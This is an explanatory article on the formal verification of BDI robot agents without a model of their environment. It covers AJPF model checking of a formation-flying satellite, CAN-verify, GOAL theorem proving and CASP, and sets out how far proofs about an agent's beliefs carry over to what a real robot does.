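# Formal verification of BDI agents without a model of their environment: what it guarantees about real robots

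## What is a BDI agent, and where does its environment begin?

A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are stored statements about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing with a plan it has selected. On an autonomous robot, the agent usually makes the high-level choices (which waypoint to visit next, whether to abandon an inspection, when to stop) and leaves the steering of wheels and joints to conventional control software. Because the agent's reasons for acting are stored as explicit symbols, they can be examined by formal verification, which uses mathematical logic to prove that a system has a stated property. Verification can show that a BDI agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, often without any model of the robot's environment.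 How far that proof assures the safety of a real robot depends on how reliably the agent's beliefs match the facts.

The BDI vocabulary comes from philosophy. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions play a distinct role in human practical reasoning and do not reduce to beliefs and desires. Computer scientists took up the idea quickly. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) dates the Procedural Reasoning System, on which later BDI programming languages built, to the same year. Rao and Georgeff (1991) developed a formal logic that gives intention equal standing with belief and desire, and Rao (1996) defined AgentSpeak(L), still one of the most widely adopted BDI languages.

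*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) makes the engineering case for three separate components with the example of OASIS, a system then on trial at Sydney airport that worked out the landing order of arriving aircraft. OASIS received wind readings only from some aircraft, at some places and times, so it could not sense the whole wind field at once and had to keep and update a record (its beliefs). It also had to represent its objectives (its desires) and remember the course of action it had already chosen (its intentions). It needed that memory because recomputing the best landing order after every change of wind takes time, during which the situation changes again, while sticking to an old order regardless risks following a plan that no longer works. Rao and Georgeff add in a footnote that beliefs give information only on the *likely* state of the environment, and can rest on assumptions,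 such as the accuracy of sensors, that sometimes fail in practice.

What the agent does with its beliefs and goals depends on its plans, which a programmer normally writes in advance. A plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is the event that makes the plan relevant, usually a new goal or a new belief. The guard is a condition, mostly on the agent's beliefs, that must hold before the agent may use the plan, and the body lists the steps to take. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, give this plan for a rescue robot that lifts rubble off earthquake victims:

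```
+!free(human) : { B human(X,Y), ~B at(X,Y), ~B clear }
                <- move_to(X,Y), +at(X,Y)
```

Under this plan, a robot that acquires the goal (`+!`) of freeing the human moves to square (X,Y) and adds (`+`) the belief that it is there. It does this if it believes (`B`) that the human is at (X,Y) and does not believe (`~B`) that it is already there itself or that the rubble is clear. `~B` tests only that a belief is absent, which is weaker than believing the opposite. A robot with no information about the rubble therefore passes the test `~B clear`, just as a robot with a full view of the rubble does. The agent records the belief `at(X,Y)` after requesting the move, and nothing in the plan compares it with a position sensor.

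A BDI agent runs its plans in a loop, which *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) divides into three phases. In the sensing phase, the agent collects messages and percepts (symbolic facts that arrive from outside, such as "safe" or "thruster x is broken"), updates its beliefs, and queues an event for each change. In the deliberation phase, it takes one event from the queue, selects a plan to handle it, attaches the plan to an intention, and picks one intention to advance. In the acting phase, it carries out one step of that intention, and the loop starts again. For the lifting robot, a message from a searching robot that a human lies at square (2,1) becomes a belief, the new belief triggers a plan that adopts the goal of freeing the human, and that goal triggers the plan above. This takes several turns of the loop.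 The agent never deals with the rubble directly. Baiardi and colleagues point out that someone programming a BDI agent needs to model only how the agent perceives a change in the world, not the change itself.

### From the sensor to the wheels

A good deal of other software sits between the world and those percepts. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) made a BDI agent responsible for one safety rule on a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. A LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Perception software flattens the cloud into a two-dimensional scan. Another piece of code finds the smallest distance in the scan and, if it falls below a threshold, sends the agent the percept `too_close`. For this rule, the agent's only information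 about the room is whether that percept is present. If the agent decides to stop the robot, the decision must pass through the software that sets the robot's velocity before it reaches the motors that turn the wheels.

Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, describe the same arrangement as typical of robots: sensors, perception algorithms, a layer that turns measurements into symbols, the decision program, motion planning and control, and actuators (the motors and other hardware that act on the world). On a satellite, the layer that produces symbols might turn a fuel pressure of 65.3 into the statement that a thruster is broken. Dennis and colleagues call this layer an "abstraction engine". Dinh and Holvoet use the term "monitors", which other researchers reserve for programs that check a running system for broken rules.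 "Discretisation layer" is the neutral term.

This layer can hold a fair amount of logic. In Dinh and Holvoet's example of a drone that inspects pylons, it uses two thresholds to classify the battery level as "ok", "low" or "critical". It also counts the inspection points as the drone reaches them in a fixed order, and reports the inspection as complete when the count reaches three. A wrong threshold or a miscount would give the decision program false statements, even if that program had no errors of its own.

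For a verifier, the environment begins wherever the verified part of the system stops, and the verifier chooses where that is. Dinh and Holvoet include the discretisation layer, the decision program and its actions in the verified part. They treat everything else as environment, including the robot's own sensors, perception algorithms, motion control and motors, as well as the weather and any passers-by. They draw the boundary there because perception algorithms are often black boxes and motion control often involves optimisation over continuous quantities that is hard to model formally, whereas the discretisation layer is ordinary code that anyone can read and formalise.

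Most studies draw the boundary even more narrowly, around the decision program alone, and treat its incoming percepts as given. This affects which errors verification can find. Suppose a programmer types the 5 cm threshold as 5 mm, so `too_close` arrives late. If the discretisation layer is inside the boundary, the error is part of the system being verified, and a proof attempt can expose it. If the layer is outside, the delay counts as the environment's behaviour, and the proof that the agent stops whenever it believes an obstacle is too close still succeeds.

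A wider boundary can include both the software and the physics. Hybrid automata can cover both in one model because they combine discrete states with equations for continuous change. Dennis and colleagues report that this approach scales badly as the decision-making grows more complex, and usually verifies a model of the software instead of the software itself. They choose the tight boundary for those reasons, and because engineers in many of their applications already trust the control system and worry mainly about the component that replaces the human pilot or operator.

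### Checking every possible run

Formal verification needs a precise description of whatever lies inside the boundary and a precise property to check. It aims for a result that covers all possible runs of the system, while testing, in simulation or on hardware, samples only some of them.

Model checking verifies a property by automatic search. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual starting point, a model M with a finite set of states, some of them initial; a relation listing which state can follow which; and a label on each state giving the basic statements true there. The tool checks whether M ⊨ φ, meaning "M satisfies property φ". A common method is to build a small automaton that accepts exactly the runs in which φ fails, combine it with the model, and search for a run that both allow. Any such run is a counterexample, which an engineer can replay to see how the system goes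 wrong. If an exhaustive search finds none, φ holds in every run of the model.

In theorem proving, the verifier describes the system in logical formulas and deduces the property from them step by step, by hand or with software that checks and partly automates the derivation. Such proofs can be more general than model checking results. Dennis and colleagues, for example, used model checking to show that a searching robot that never believes it sees a human will eventually believe it has visited every square of its grid. The grid was three squares by three, and the formula named each of the nine squares. A deductive proof could in principle cover grids of any size, but producing one takes time and expertise.

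Ordinary model checking verifies a model, which may differ from the program that eventually runs. Program model checking avoids this problem by exploring the runs of the actual program. Java Pathfinder makes this feasible for Java programs by replacing the virtual machine, the software that executes them, with one that can back up to an earlier point and try a different continuation. AJPF extends Java Pathfinder to check BDI agents. Dennis and colleagues warn that program model checking is typically much slower than checking a model.

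Both kinds of model checking face state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as inputs and components are added. An agent with ten yes-or-no percepts can receive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations each time it senses, and one with twenty can receive 1,048,576. Unless something rules combinations out, the checker has to consider every one on each turn of the agent's loop. Adding a second agent multiplies the total again. This is a major reason to draw a tight boundary, because the checker doesn't have to explore the internal states of components left outside it.

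### Properties of beliefs and properties of the world

The properties themselves are formulas of temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. The operator □ means "always", at this and every later moment. Dennis and colleagues verified the following for the searching robot:

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

At every moment, if the robot believes it can leave, then it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. The operator ◇ means "eventually" (now or later). *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) gives the example ◇B at_goal, which means that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. Formulas with □ typically express safety properties (something bad never happens), and those with ◇ express liveness properties (something good eventually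 happens).

The remaining operator, B, means "the agent believes". In program model checking, B f is true at a given moment exactly when f follows from the agent's stored beliefs by the rules of its programming language. Evaluating B person_in_path therefore means querying the program's data, not checking whether a person is actually in the path. The more abstract logic of Rao and Georgeff also allows false beliefs. Its axioms require an agent's beliefs to be consistent, but they do not include B f ⇒ f, which would make every belief true.

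Two kinds of property follow. An internal property concerns only the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and chosen actions, while an external property concerns what happens in the world. Dennis and colleagues exchange external for internal on purpose. Where a conventional verifier would try to prove □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, they check □B¬bad, and where the conventional target is ◇good they check ◇B good. They are open about the cost: the resulting guarantees cover the system's decisions and leave out its external effects. (They paraphrase □B¬bad as the agent never believing that something bad happens. Strictly, that is the weaker formula □¬B bad, which an agent with no beliefs on the matter also satisfies. With properties of this sort the exact placing of "not" can decide what has been proved.)

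Consider a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. An internal safety property for it is that the robot never moves while believing a person is in its path:

□¬(B person_in_path ∧ A move)

Here, the formula A move is true when moving is the agent's latest action. The external property that the hospital cares about is that the robot never hits a person, □¬hit_person. Neither formula implies the other. A robot whose camera misses a child can satisfy the internal property in every run and still hit the child. A robot that drives at someone it has detected violates the internal property, but may hit nobody if the person jumps aside. The two properties are still clearly related, since a robot that ignored its own beliefs about people would be dangerous. A model checker can determine whether the internal property holds by examining the decision program and its possible percepts. How far does that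 result support the claim that the robot never hits a person?

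## How is an agent's reasoning checked on its own?

A model checker needs a source of percepts to explore the runs of a decision program. Dennis and colleagues list the percepts that could reach the agent, without describing how the world behaves, and the checker tries the program on every combination of them. An internal property that passes this check holds whichever of the listed percepts arrive. As the researchers acknowledge, this source of percepts is still a model of the environment, but a very permissive one. It contains no physics, and no percept in it rules out or causes another.

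Their method has five steps:

1. Write the agent program, or a model of it, and describe its interface: the percepts and messages that can come in, and the actions and messages that can go out.
2. Model check the program in an environment that may deliver any combination of those inputs. This establishes an internal property φ.
3. Write down, as a logical formula ψ, whatever the engineers know or assume about the real environment, and deduce further properties from φ and ψ together.
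4. Go back to step 1 when the agent program changes, and to step 3 when knowledge of the environment improves.
5. If there are several agents, check each one separately and combine the results by deduction.

The environment in step 2 is meant to be an over-approximation, a model that allows every behaviour of the real environment and possibly more. If a property must hold in every run and no run in this larger set breaks it, no real run does either. However, the checker can raise false alarms, because a counterexample may depend on percepts that could never arrive together. In a cruise-control example, the checker explored runs in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same moment. It is debatable whether this is a false alarm, since a faulty sensor could report both at once.

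Step 3 uses ordinary logic. If the program satisfies φ, the environment satisfies ψ, and φ ∧ ψ ⇒ ξ, then the program and the environment together satisfy ξ. A verifier can also put the assumption ψ in the formula being checked. The checker then establishes ψ ⇒ φ, so φ holds in every run where ψ holds. If a separate analysis shows that the control system makes ψ true, then φ holds for the agent and the control system together. The satellite proofs described below put their assumptions in the formula.

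### A satellite and its list of percepts

The fullest worked example is a satellite in low Earth orbit that has to fly to an assigned position in a formation and stay there. Such a satellite needs some autonomy because it is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass. The satellite has thrusters along the x, y and z axes. Each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one ruptures.

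The software has four parts. The reasoning engine is the BDI agent. The physical engine contains the feedback controllers that operate the thrusters, and the continuous engine calculates routes. The abstraction engine is the discretisation layer, and all communication between the agent and the two numerical engines goes through it. The agent receives information about the satellite only through the symbolic facts that the abstraction engine adds or removes.

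This design made step 1 easy. Dennis and colleagues read through the abstraction engine's code, noted each instruction that adds or removes a fact, and arrived at this list:

- `close_to(Pos)`: the satellite is near position Pos.
- `broken(X)`: thruster X is broken.
- `thruster_bank_line(X, B, L)`: thruster X is using bank B and fuel line L.
- `get_close_to(Pos, P)`: P is a plan for reaching position Pos.

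They then worked out the values that could fill the brackets. There were three possible thrusters, the bank and line could each be 1 or 2, and the position had eight possible values, such as `middle` and `topleft`. The continuous engine generates a name for each plan as it runs, so they couldn't list the names in advance. But the agent only passes the name on without examining it, so a single placeholder, `plan`, could stand for all of them.

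Even this short list is too long to check in full. Counting two banks and two lines for each thruster, it contains 31 facts (8 + 3 + 12 + 8). Each may be present or absent, which gives 2³¹, or more than two billion, combinations. The team therefore shortened the list for each proof. In every proof about a single satellite, for example, the only position included was the middle of a line. So "every combination of percepts" means every combination of the percepts that the verifier chose to include. The team made this selection by hand and wanted to automate it, because the checker never tests an input that the verifier has overlooked.

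### How the checker runs the program

The satellite's agent is written in Gwendolen, a BDI language whose plans look like the lifting robot's plan shown earlier. A Gwendolen program needs an interpreter, which reads the plans and runs the loop of sensing, deliberating and acting. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes the toolkit behind this interpreter, the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL). AIL is a collection of Java classes for the parts BDI languages share, such as belief bases, plan libraries and intentions. An intention in AIL is a stack of rows. Each row contains a step the agent has yet to take, the event that prompted it, and the guard that must hold before the agent takes it.

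The agent program runs in the Gwendolen interpreter, which runs on Java Pathfinder, a virtual machine that can return to an earlier state and try a different continuation. AJPF extends Java Pathfinder with a language for stating properties and code that determines when to check them. AIL and AJPF form the MCAPL framework.

Because the interpreter is ordinary Java, the search covers both the agent's actual program and the code that executes it. Earlier work on AgentSpeak required translating programs into the input language of an existing model checker, which was laborious and could introduce errors. AIL also allows the checker to be used with other languages. The team wrote interpreters for GOAL in about two weeks and SAAPL in about one, and verified a system that mixed GOAL, SAAPL and Gwendolen agents. They did not prove that the interpreters follow the published definitions of those languages.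 A proof in AJPF is therefore about the program as executed by this interpreter, and it applies most directly to a robot that uses the same one.

AJPF runs one full turn of an agent's reasoning cycle and then evaluates the property. It represents the property as a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite runs, and advances this automaton alongside the program. A "state" in the results below is a state of the two combined. If Java Pathfinder reaches a state it has already visited, it abandons the path and returns to the most recent choice with an untried option. Incidental data such as a counter that increases on every turn would make each state look new, so AIL's designers marked such data for the checker to ignore.

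Checking the property once per cycle saves time, with the small drawback that it misses any belief the agent gains and loses within one cycle.

The percepts come from a small Java environment written for the verification, which uses a random number generator to draw a new set each time the agent acts. Suppose the verifier has admitted only `close_to(middle)` and `get_close_to(middle, plan)`, and the agent requests a route to the middle position from the continuous engine. The request counts as an action, so the environment draws one of four possible sets: neither percept, the first alone, the second alone, or both. An ordinary run would follow only the set drawn. Java Pathfinder treats the call to the generator as a branch in its search. It saves the program's state, follows one outcome as far as necessary, then restores the state and follows the next, until it has tried all four.

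The checker examines extremely unlikely percepts as thoroughly as routine ones. For example, it follows the branch in which the satellite has only just requested a route when it receives a percept that it has already arrived.

To limit the search, Dennis and colleagues assumed that reasoning takes no time and that only actions have duration, so percepts change only when the agent acts. The proofs therefore don't cover runs in which percepts change during reasoning. For example, if a thruster fails while a real agent is reasoning, the agent may perceive the failure between two reasoning steps, but the checker never explores that run.

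### What a property can mention

The property language has five operators for the agent and its inputs. In the table, f stands for a simple statement such as `broken(x)`.

| Operator | True when | Satellite example |
|---|---|---|
| B f (belief) | f follows from the agent's beliefs by the rules of its programming language | B broken(x): the agent believes thruster x is broken |
| G f (goal) | f is among the agent's goals | G in_position(middle): the agent has the goal of being in the middle position |
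| I f (intention) | f is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it | I in_position(middle): the agent has also chosen a way to get there |
| A f (action) | f is the most recent action to change the environment, and this agent took it | A perf(execute(plan)): the agent has just ordered the plan's execution |
| P f (percept) | f is a percept that currently holds in the environment | P broken(x): the environment is presenting thruster x as broken |

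The operator P comes closest to describing the world outside the agent, but the "environment" it refers to is the software connected to the agent program. In these proofs, that software supplies percepts at random, so P broken(x) can be true even when no thruster exists.

Formulas combine these operators with "not", "or" and operators for time. The basic time operator is U, or "until". φ U ψ means that ψ eventually holds and that φ holds at every moment before then. "Eventually φ" (◇φ) can then be defined as true U φ, and "always φ" (□φ) as ¬◇¬φ.

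The language is deliberately limited and cannot express one agent's beliefs about another's. It also has no "for all" or "there exists", so a verifier has to write out every case. The published grammar allows only simple statements after B, so the checker can test □¬B bad (the agent never believes "bad") but not the stronger □B¬bad (the agent always believes "not bad"). To test the stronger claim, a programmer would have to give the agent a separate belief, such as `safe`, and the property would have to refer to it.

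### What the satellite checks found

The first check asked whether a satellite with no thruster faults will eventually believe that it is holding its position, ◇B maintaining(middle). With unrestricted percepts this is false. In some runs the random environment never delivers a route, and the agent waits for one forever. Dennis and colleagues excluded such runs with two assumptions:

PlanningSucceeds(middle): □(A query(get_close_to(middle, P)) ⇒ ◇B have_plan(middle, plan))

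PlanExecutionSucceeds(middle): □(A perf(execute(plan)) ⇒ ◇B in_position(middle))

PlanningSucceeds assumes that an agent that asks for a route eventually believes it has one. PlanExecutionSucceeds assumes that an agent that orders the execution of a plan eventually believes it is in position. The checker proved that if both hold, the agent eventually believes it is maintaining the middle position. The team also dropped PlanningSucceeds and proved the weaker result that the agent either eventually believes it is maintaining its position or never believes it has a plan.

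The next check allowed all three thrusters to fail. It kept both assumptions but weakened the conclusion, requiring only that the agent either eventually believes it is maintaining its position or believes that a thruster is broken. This is easy to satisfy, since the property holds in any run where the agent believes a thruster is broken, whatever the agent does about the fault.

To cover the repair, the team added two more assumptions about thruster x. ChangingLineSucceeds(x) is the assumption that after the agent switches fuel lines, it eventually stops believing the thruster is broken. The other is that a broken thruster never leads the agent to abort because of thruster failure. Under all four assumptions, the checker proved that the agent eventually believes it is maintaining its position. The assumption about aborting excludes the hardest cases, in which a fault on the second fuel line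 forces the satellite to give up. The agent's rule counts a fault as repairable only while the thruster is on its first line.

The 2013 preprint and the journal version, accepted in August 2014, give slightly different figures for these checks. Both sets of figures come from a dual-core 2.8 GHz MacBook with 8 GB of memory.

| Thrusters that may fail | Percepts the checker could deliver | Assumptions | Preprint | Journal version |
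|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | `close_to(middle)` and `get_close_to(middle, plan)` | 2 | 33 states, 10 s | 33 states, 12 s |
| x, y and z | The above, plus a fault report and a fuel-line report for each thruster | 2 | 16,609 states, 1 h 18 min 42 s | 16,609 states, 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| x only | As with no faults, plus a fault report and a fuel-line report for x | 4 | 2,890 states, 7 min 19 s | 2,754 states, 9 min 4 s |

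If each percept can be present or absent independently, the agent may receive 4 different sets of percepts after an action in the first check, 256 in the second and 16 in the third. The number of percepts thus explains much of the growth, but the formula also contributes. Each added assumption rules out runs but enlarges the automaton that represents the property, since the checker has to track whether each run satisfies the assumption. The team could not repeat the four-assumption proof with all three thrusters because the automaton became too large to construct in a reasonable time.

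The number of states is also a poor guide to how long a check takes. Gwendolen agents can draw conclusions from their beliefs using rules in the style of Prolog, a logic programming language, which run slowly. When the search-and-rescue robot's grid was enlarged from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 squares, the number of states rose from 52 to 187, but the time rose from 31 seconds to just over 14 minutes.

The checks also exposed errors in software that had already been tested. The team had run the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures at specified points, and on physical test satellites, which they pushed off course by hand. Model checking then revealed cases that the agent's plans did not cover, all involving information that changed very quickly. In one, the agent has already aborted its manoeuvre when it learns that another thruster has broken. In another, a thruster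 that the agent has repaired reports a fault again. The programmers added plans for these cases.

The satellite's own software can produce the repeated fault report. After a change of fuel line, the abstraction engine waits, then removes the fact that the thruster is broken, and adds it back if the next reading still shows low pressure. The checker tried a fault report after every action, while a gremlin would have produced this sequence only by inserting the right failure at the right moment. The team does not say how many such gaps it found, or how likely any of them was to occur in flight.

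The satellite study extends to a group of four satellites and a fifth agent, the leader, which assigns their positions. The leader has no sensors, so its only inputs are messages from other agents. The researchers identified the possible messages by looking for `send` instructions in the other agents' code, which leaves out corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents. If every satellite it instructs eventually reports back, the leader eventually believes that the line has formed. Verifying this took 1,381 states and about 18 minutes. A separate check of one follower covers part of the assumption that satellites report back. It shows that if planning and plan execution succeed, the follower eventually believes it has told the leader that it is in place. Deriving the leader's assumption from this result also requires assuming that messages arrive.

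Checking agents one at a time takes much less computation than checking them together. In the search-and-rescue example, checking two robots together took 254 states and 78 seconds, while checking them separately took 52 states for one and 28 for the other, and 25 seconds in total.

One of the leader's safety properties is described as guaranteeing that the leader never believes it has assigned one satellite to two positions at once. The printed formula only rules out believing that satellite 1 is on the left, in the middle and on the right all at once, so it would still hold if the leader believed it had put the satellite both on the left and in the middle. The error may be only in the printing, but a reader who relies on the description would overestimate what the formula guarantees.

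### Why leave the physics out?

The main alternative is to model the agent, the control system and the physical world as one hybrid automaton. A satellite could have one discrete state for "thrusting" and another for "drifting", each with its own equations for position and velocity. Other conditions specify when the satellite must leave a state and what its position and velocity are when it enters the next one. The model checker calculates the range of positions and velocities reachable in each state, carries that range into the next state, and continues until it has covered the whole automaton.

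Dennis and colleagues give several reasons why this scales badly with complicated decisions. The range of values in one state depends on the values the system had when it entered, which depend on earlier states. A verifier therefore usually has to analyse the whole automaton at once and can reuse little of that work after a change. In linear hybrid automata, the most widely used kind, conditions can only be linear inequalities joined by "and", so a decision that takes one logical rule in a BDI program may need a chain of discrete states. The tools also tend to split each discrete state into several, one for each range of values, which makes an automaton with many discrete states hard to check.

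They also object that a hybrid automaton is a model of the system, not the program that runs on it. Programmers do not normally use the automaton to implement the software, because it describes the physical world as well. This matters for certification because assessors need evidence about the code that will run, and an autonomous decision-maker may be the only new component in an otherwise familiar machine.

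Modelling the whole environment can also make a proof's assumptions hard to see. Anyone who models a satellite's surroundings has to simplify them, and the simplifications become part of an executable model. A proof that the satellite always reaches its position depends on all of them, but its users, or even the modellers, may not know what they all are. In the satellite proofs here, by contrast, the theorem includes the assumption that planning succeeds, and a table lists the percepts that the checker could deliver, so a reader can see both without opening the code.

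This advantage is only partial. The assumption that percepts change only when the agent acts is built into the Java environment. The paper describes it in the text, but it appears in neither the theorem nor the table. The selection of percepts can also undo the over-approximation that the method relies on. For example, a satellite whose thruster y might fail can behave in ways that the environment of the four-assumption proof does not allow. The table discloses this, but readers could miss it.

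Hybrid methods address some of the objections. PHAVer, a model checker for linear hybrid automata, can check the physical system with a simplified controller and then the controller with a simplified physical system, a basic approach that Dennis and colleagues call substantially similar to their own. KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, allows richer conditions and lets a verifier prove parts separately, but its proofs take skilled people a long time and its programming language makes complex decisions cumbersome to write. Dennis and colleagues base their claim that hybrid automata scale badly with complex decisions on argument and earlier studies, and did not run a hybrid tool on the satellite for comparison.

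People who build hybrid models often replace the decision-making with an arbitrary choice among the possible decisions and concentrate on the physics. Dennis and colleagues do the reverse, and they describe the two approaches as complementary. For instance, their verification of the cruise-control agent builds on an existing KeYmaera proof about safe distances between cars.

Speed was the largest practical obstacle to their approach. At about three and a half states per second, the three-thruster check took well over an hour for a program with eight yes-or-no percepts. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues explained that Java Pathfinder was already slow for a model checker and that AJPF added a layer of agent reasoning on top of it. They pointed to a 2010 comparison by Jongmans and colleagues, which found similar slowness in every checker for agent languages built on an existing model checker. By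 2014 the team had begun using AJPF to generate a model of the agent program and pass it to faster checkers such as Spin and NuSMV. This gives up part of what program model checking offers, because the faster checker searches a model extracted from the program. The timings all date from 2013 and 2014, so they show how checking time grows with percepts and assumptions, but not what AJPF can handle on current hardware.

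## How do different verification methods treat the environment?

The satellite's checker drew percepts at random from a short list. Other verification methods use something else in place of these random percepts, or nothing at all. In 2020 Dinh and Holvoet criticized the available methods, claiming that most either check an agent's internal reasoning without considering its environment or assume a special kind of environment, such as a grid or a graph.

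One way to test the claim is to ask, for each method, where the agent's percepts come from and how its own actions affect them. For example, if a patrol robot on floor 1 of a two-storey building decides to go to floor 2, what does each method allow it to believe next?

### Actions that always work

In the simplest approach, the robot now believes it is on floor 2 without needing a percept, because the model contains no environment to produce one.

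Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, in *CAN-verify*, use this robot to demonstrate a verification tool for people with no training in formal methods. Its agents are written in the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), which extends AgentSpeak with features such as recovery from failed plans. The move between floors looks like this:

```
go_to_F2: at_F1 <- <{at_F1}, {at_F2}>
```

The agent may take the action if it believes `at_F1`. Taking it deletes the beliefs in the first pair of braces and adds those in the second. In general, an action with deletions D and additions E turns the belief base B into (B \ D) ∪ E. Cleaning likewise replaces `F1_dirty` with `F1_clean`. A real robot with a full dust bag might leave the floor dirty, but the model has no run in which that happens. Xu and colleagues state that the tool does not execute actions and only records their outcomes.

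The tool confirmed that the patrol always ends in success. For a stronger guarantee, a user can list several sets of initial beliefs, and the tool repeats the check for each. The robot also passed when it started on floor 2. Xu and colleagues describe these sets as different initial environments, but they differ only in what the robot believes at the start, and after that only the robot's own actions change anything. Even without outside events, the time needed to build the model grew exponentially with the number of floors, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours.

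Users write requirements in fixed English phrases, such as "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_venue holds", which the tool turns into a temporal formula. Xu and colleagues describe this example as a check that the agent eventually arrives at the venue, but the formula covers only the belief. In a model where driving to the venue automatically adds the belief `at_venue`, the difference between holding that belief and being at the venue cannot appear in any run.

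*Modelling and verifying BDI agents with bigraphs* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2022) provides the theory behind the tool. A bigraph is a diagram of objects that can sit inside one another and be linked together, and rewriting rules turn one diagram into the next. Archibald and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and plans as four regions of a bigraph, and prove that every step allowed by the definition of CAN corresponds to a finite sequence of rewrites. The program BigraphER then generates all reachable diagrams, and the model checker PRISM tests properties on them.

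The bigraph model omits the environment, but its check of the agent can be broader than AJPF's. An AJPF proof applies to one interpreter. Xu and colleagues point out that the Gwendolen interpreter always takes the first applicable plan, while the definition of a BDI language usually permits any applicable plan. The bigraph model explores all the applicable plans.

Verification without a model of the environment can also find real mistakes. In one example, a drone analyses dust and takes aerial photographs after a volcanic eruption, switching between the two tasks. Both need working memory and storage. The checker found runs in which the drone saves its photographs before sending the dust results, so the storage runs out and the mission fails. When Xu and colleagues made the drone do one task after the other, the mission always succeeded. The mistake was entirely in the agent's plans, so a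 model of the volcano would not have helped to find it.

Archibald and colleagues model a drone that has to fetch an object and has backup plans for engine and sensor malfunctions. They verify that the task ends in success regardless of any malfunction. But they also state that their encoding is limited to environments that change only when the agent changes them, so a malfunction can enter the model only through the initial beliefs or as a programmed effect of one of the drone's actions. They therefore did not check runs in which an engine fails in mid-flight without the drone causing it.

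Theorem proving for GOAL, another BDI language, removes the environment in a similar way. Jensen, in *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent*, verifies an agent that collects coloured blocks from the rooms of a simulated building. GOAL programmers normally leave the effects of an action out of its description, because the agent is supposed to perceive them. The program's `goTo` action accordingly lists no effects. A separate rule adds the belief `in(X)` when the matching percept arrives, and another deletes it when the percept has gone. For the proof, Jensen takes these rules about perception and rewrites them as effects of the action:

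{B(in(r₀) ∧ ¬in(r₁))} goTo(r₁) {B(in(r₁) ∧ ¬in(r₀))}

This is a Hoare triple without the condition that allows the agent to choose the action. If the formula on the left is true before the action, the formula on the right is true after it. The percept no longer appears, and going to a room now means that the agent believes it is there.

The proof links a series of such steps. To prove that condition φ leads to condition ψ, Jensen shows that every action taken when φ holds and ψ does not will either preserve φ or bring about ψ, and that at least one action brings about ψ. The series ends with B collect(red), so the theorem is that the agent will come to believe it has collected the red block.

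Jensen lists four assumptions that the translation needs: only the agent acts, each action has a single possible outcome, the agent starts with complete knowledge of its environment, and actions take no time. An agent in this building normally learns where a block is by entering the room, so to meet the third assumption, Jensen wrote the block's location into the agent's initial beliefs. He acknowledges that handling percepts is an unsolved problem for this kind of framework, and that such a framework cannot represent changes the agent did not cause.

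### One environment, written by hand

The first model checkers for AgentSpeak programs required the user to supply the environment. *Model Checking Multi-Agent Programs with CASP* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2003) describes a toolkit that automatically translates agents written in a finite version of AgentSpeak into the input language of the model checker Spin, or into Java for Java Pathfinder. Before checking can start, the user must also write the agents' environment in the chosen checker's language.

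In the Spin version that Bordini, Fisher and colleagues describe in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, the environment is a process that reads the agents' actions from one channel and changes the percepts stored in another. On each cycle, an agent adds every percept that it does not yet believe and drops beliefs that no longer appear among the percepts. The patrol robot would come to believe it is on floor 2 only after the environment process had put `at_F2` in the percept channel. The lift can break down in this model only if whoever writes the environment process includes that possibility.

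The CASP example is a series of ten auctions, in which the environment announces each auction and names the highest bidder as the winner. Agent 1 always bids 6, agent 2 bids 4, and agent 3 bids 3. If agent 3 has won nothing after a set number of auctions, it proposes an alliance to agent 2, which then bids 0 while agent 3 bids 7 for both of them. One verified property links the two agents' belief in their alliance to a later win for agent 3. The formula contains `winner(ag3)` outside any belief operator, so it is about the auction's actual result rather than anyone's belief about it. A CAN model has no auction for such a formula to refer to. But the result holds for this auctioneer and these bidders, and the alliance would lose if a fourth agent bid 8.

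A hand-written environment can be less rigid. In Spin's language, a process can choose arbitrarily between options, and the tool checks every choice, so a cautious author can include a lift that may or may not arrive. The amount of freedom the author allows is important, and readers of a proof have to look at the environment's code to see how much there is.

Some assumptions about the environment are entered as settings of the translator. Spin needs a limit on every data structure, so the user states how many events an agent may have waiting at once. Bordini and colleagues advise choosing this number by considering how dynamic the environment is likely to be. If a run exceeds the limit, the verification stops with an error, so the assumption cannot fail unnoticed within the model.

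### Percepts that change freely

In the satellite's environment, unlike in CAN, an action has no influence on the percepts that follow it. If the patrol robot's percepts are `at_F1` and `at_F2`, then after it sets off for floor 2 it may receive either, both or neither. A safety property that passes this check holds however badly the lift behaves. But it is false in this environment that the robot always finishes its patrol, because `at_F2` may never arrive. CAN-verify can prove that the robot always finishes with the same plans, because every move in its model succeeds.

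Dinh and Holvoet describe several studies of a home-care robot that also leave the percepts free. In two of them, the environment is a set of variables for high-level sensor information, such as whether the fridge door is open. Each variable can change at any time, whereas the satellite's percepts change only when the agent acts. One of these studies also automatically translates the robot's decision rules into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. The studies don't model what causes the door to open, so the behaviours checked can include the door opening and closing at every step with nobody in the house.

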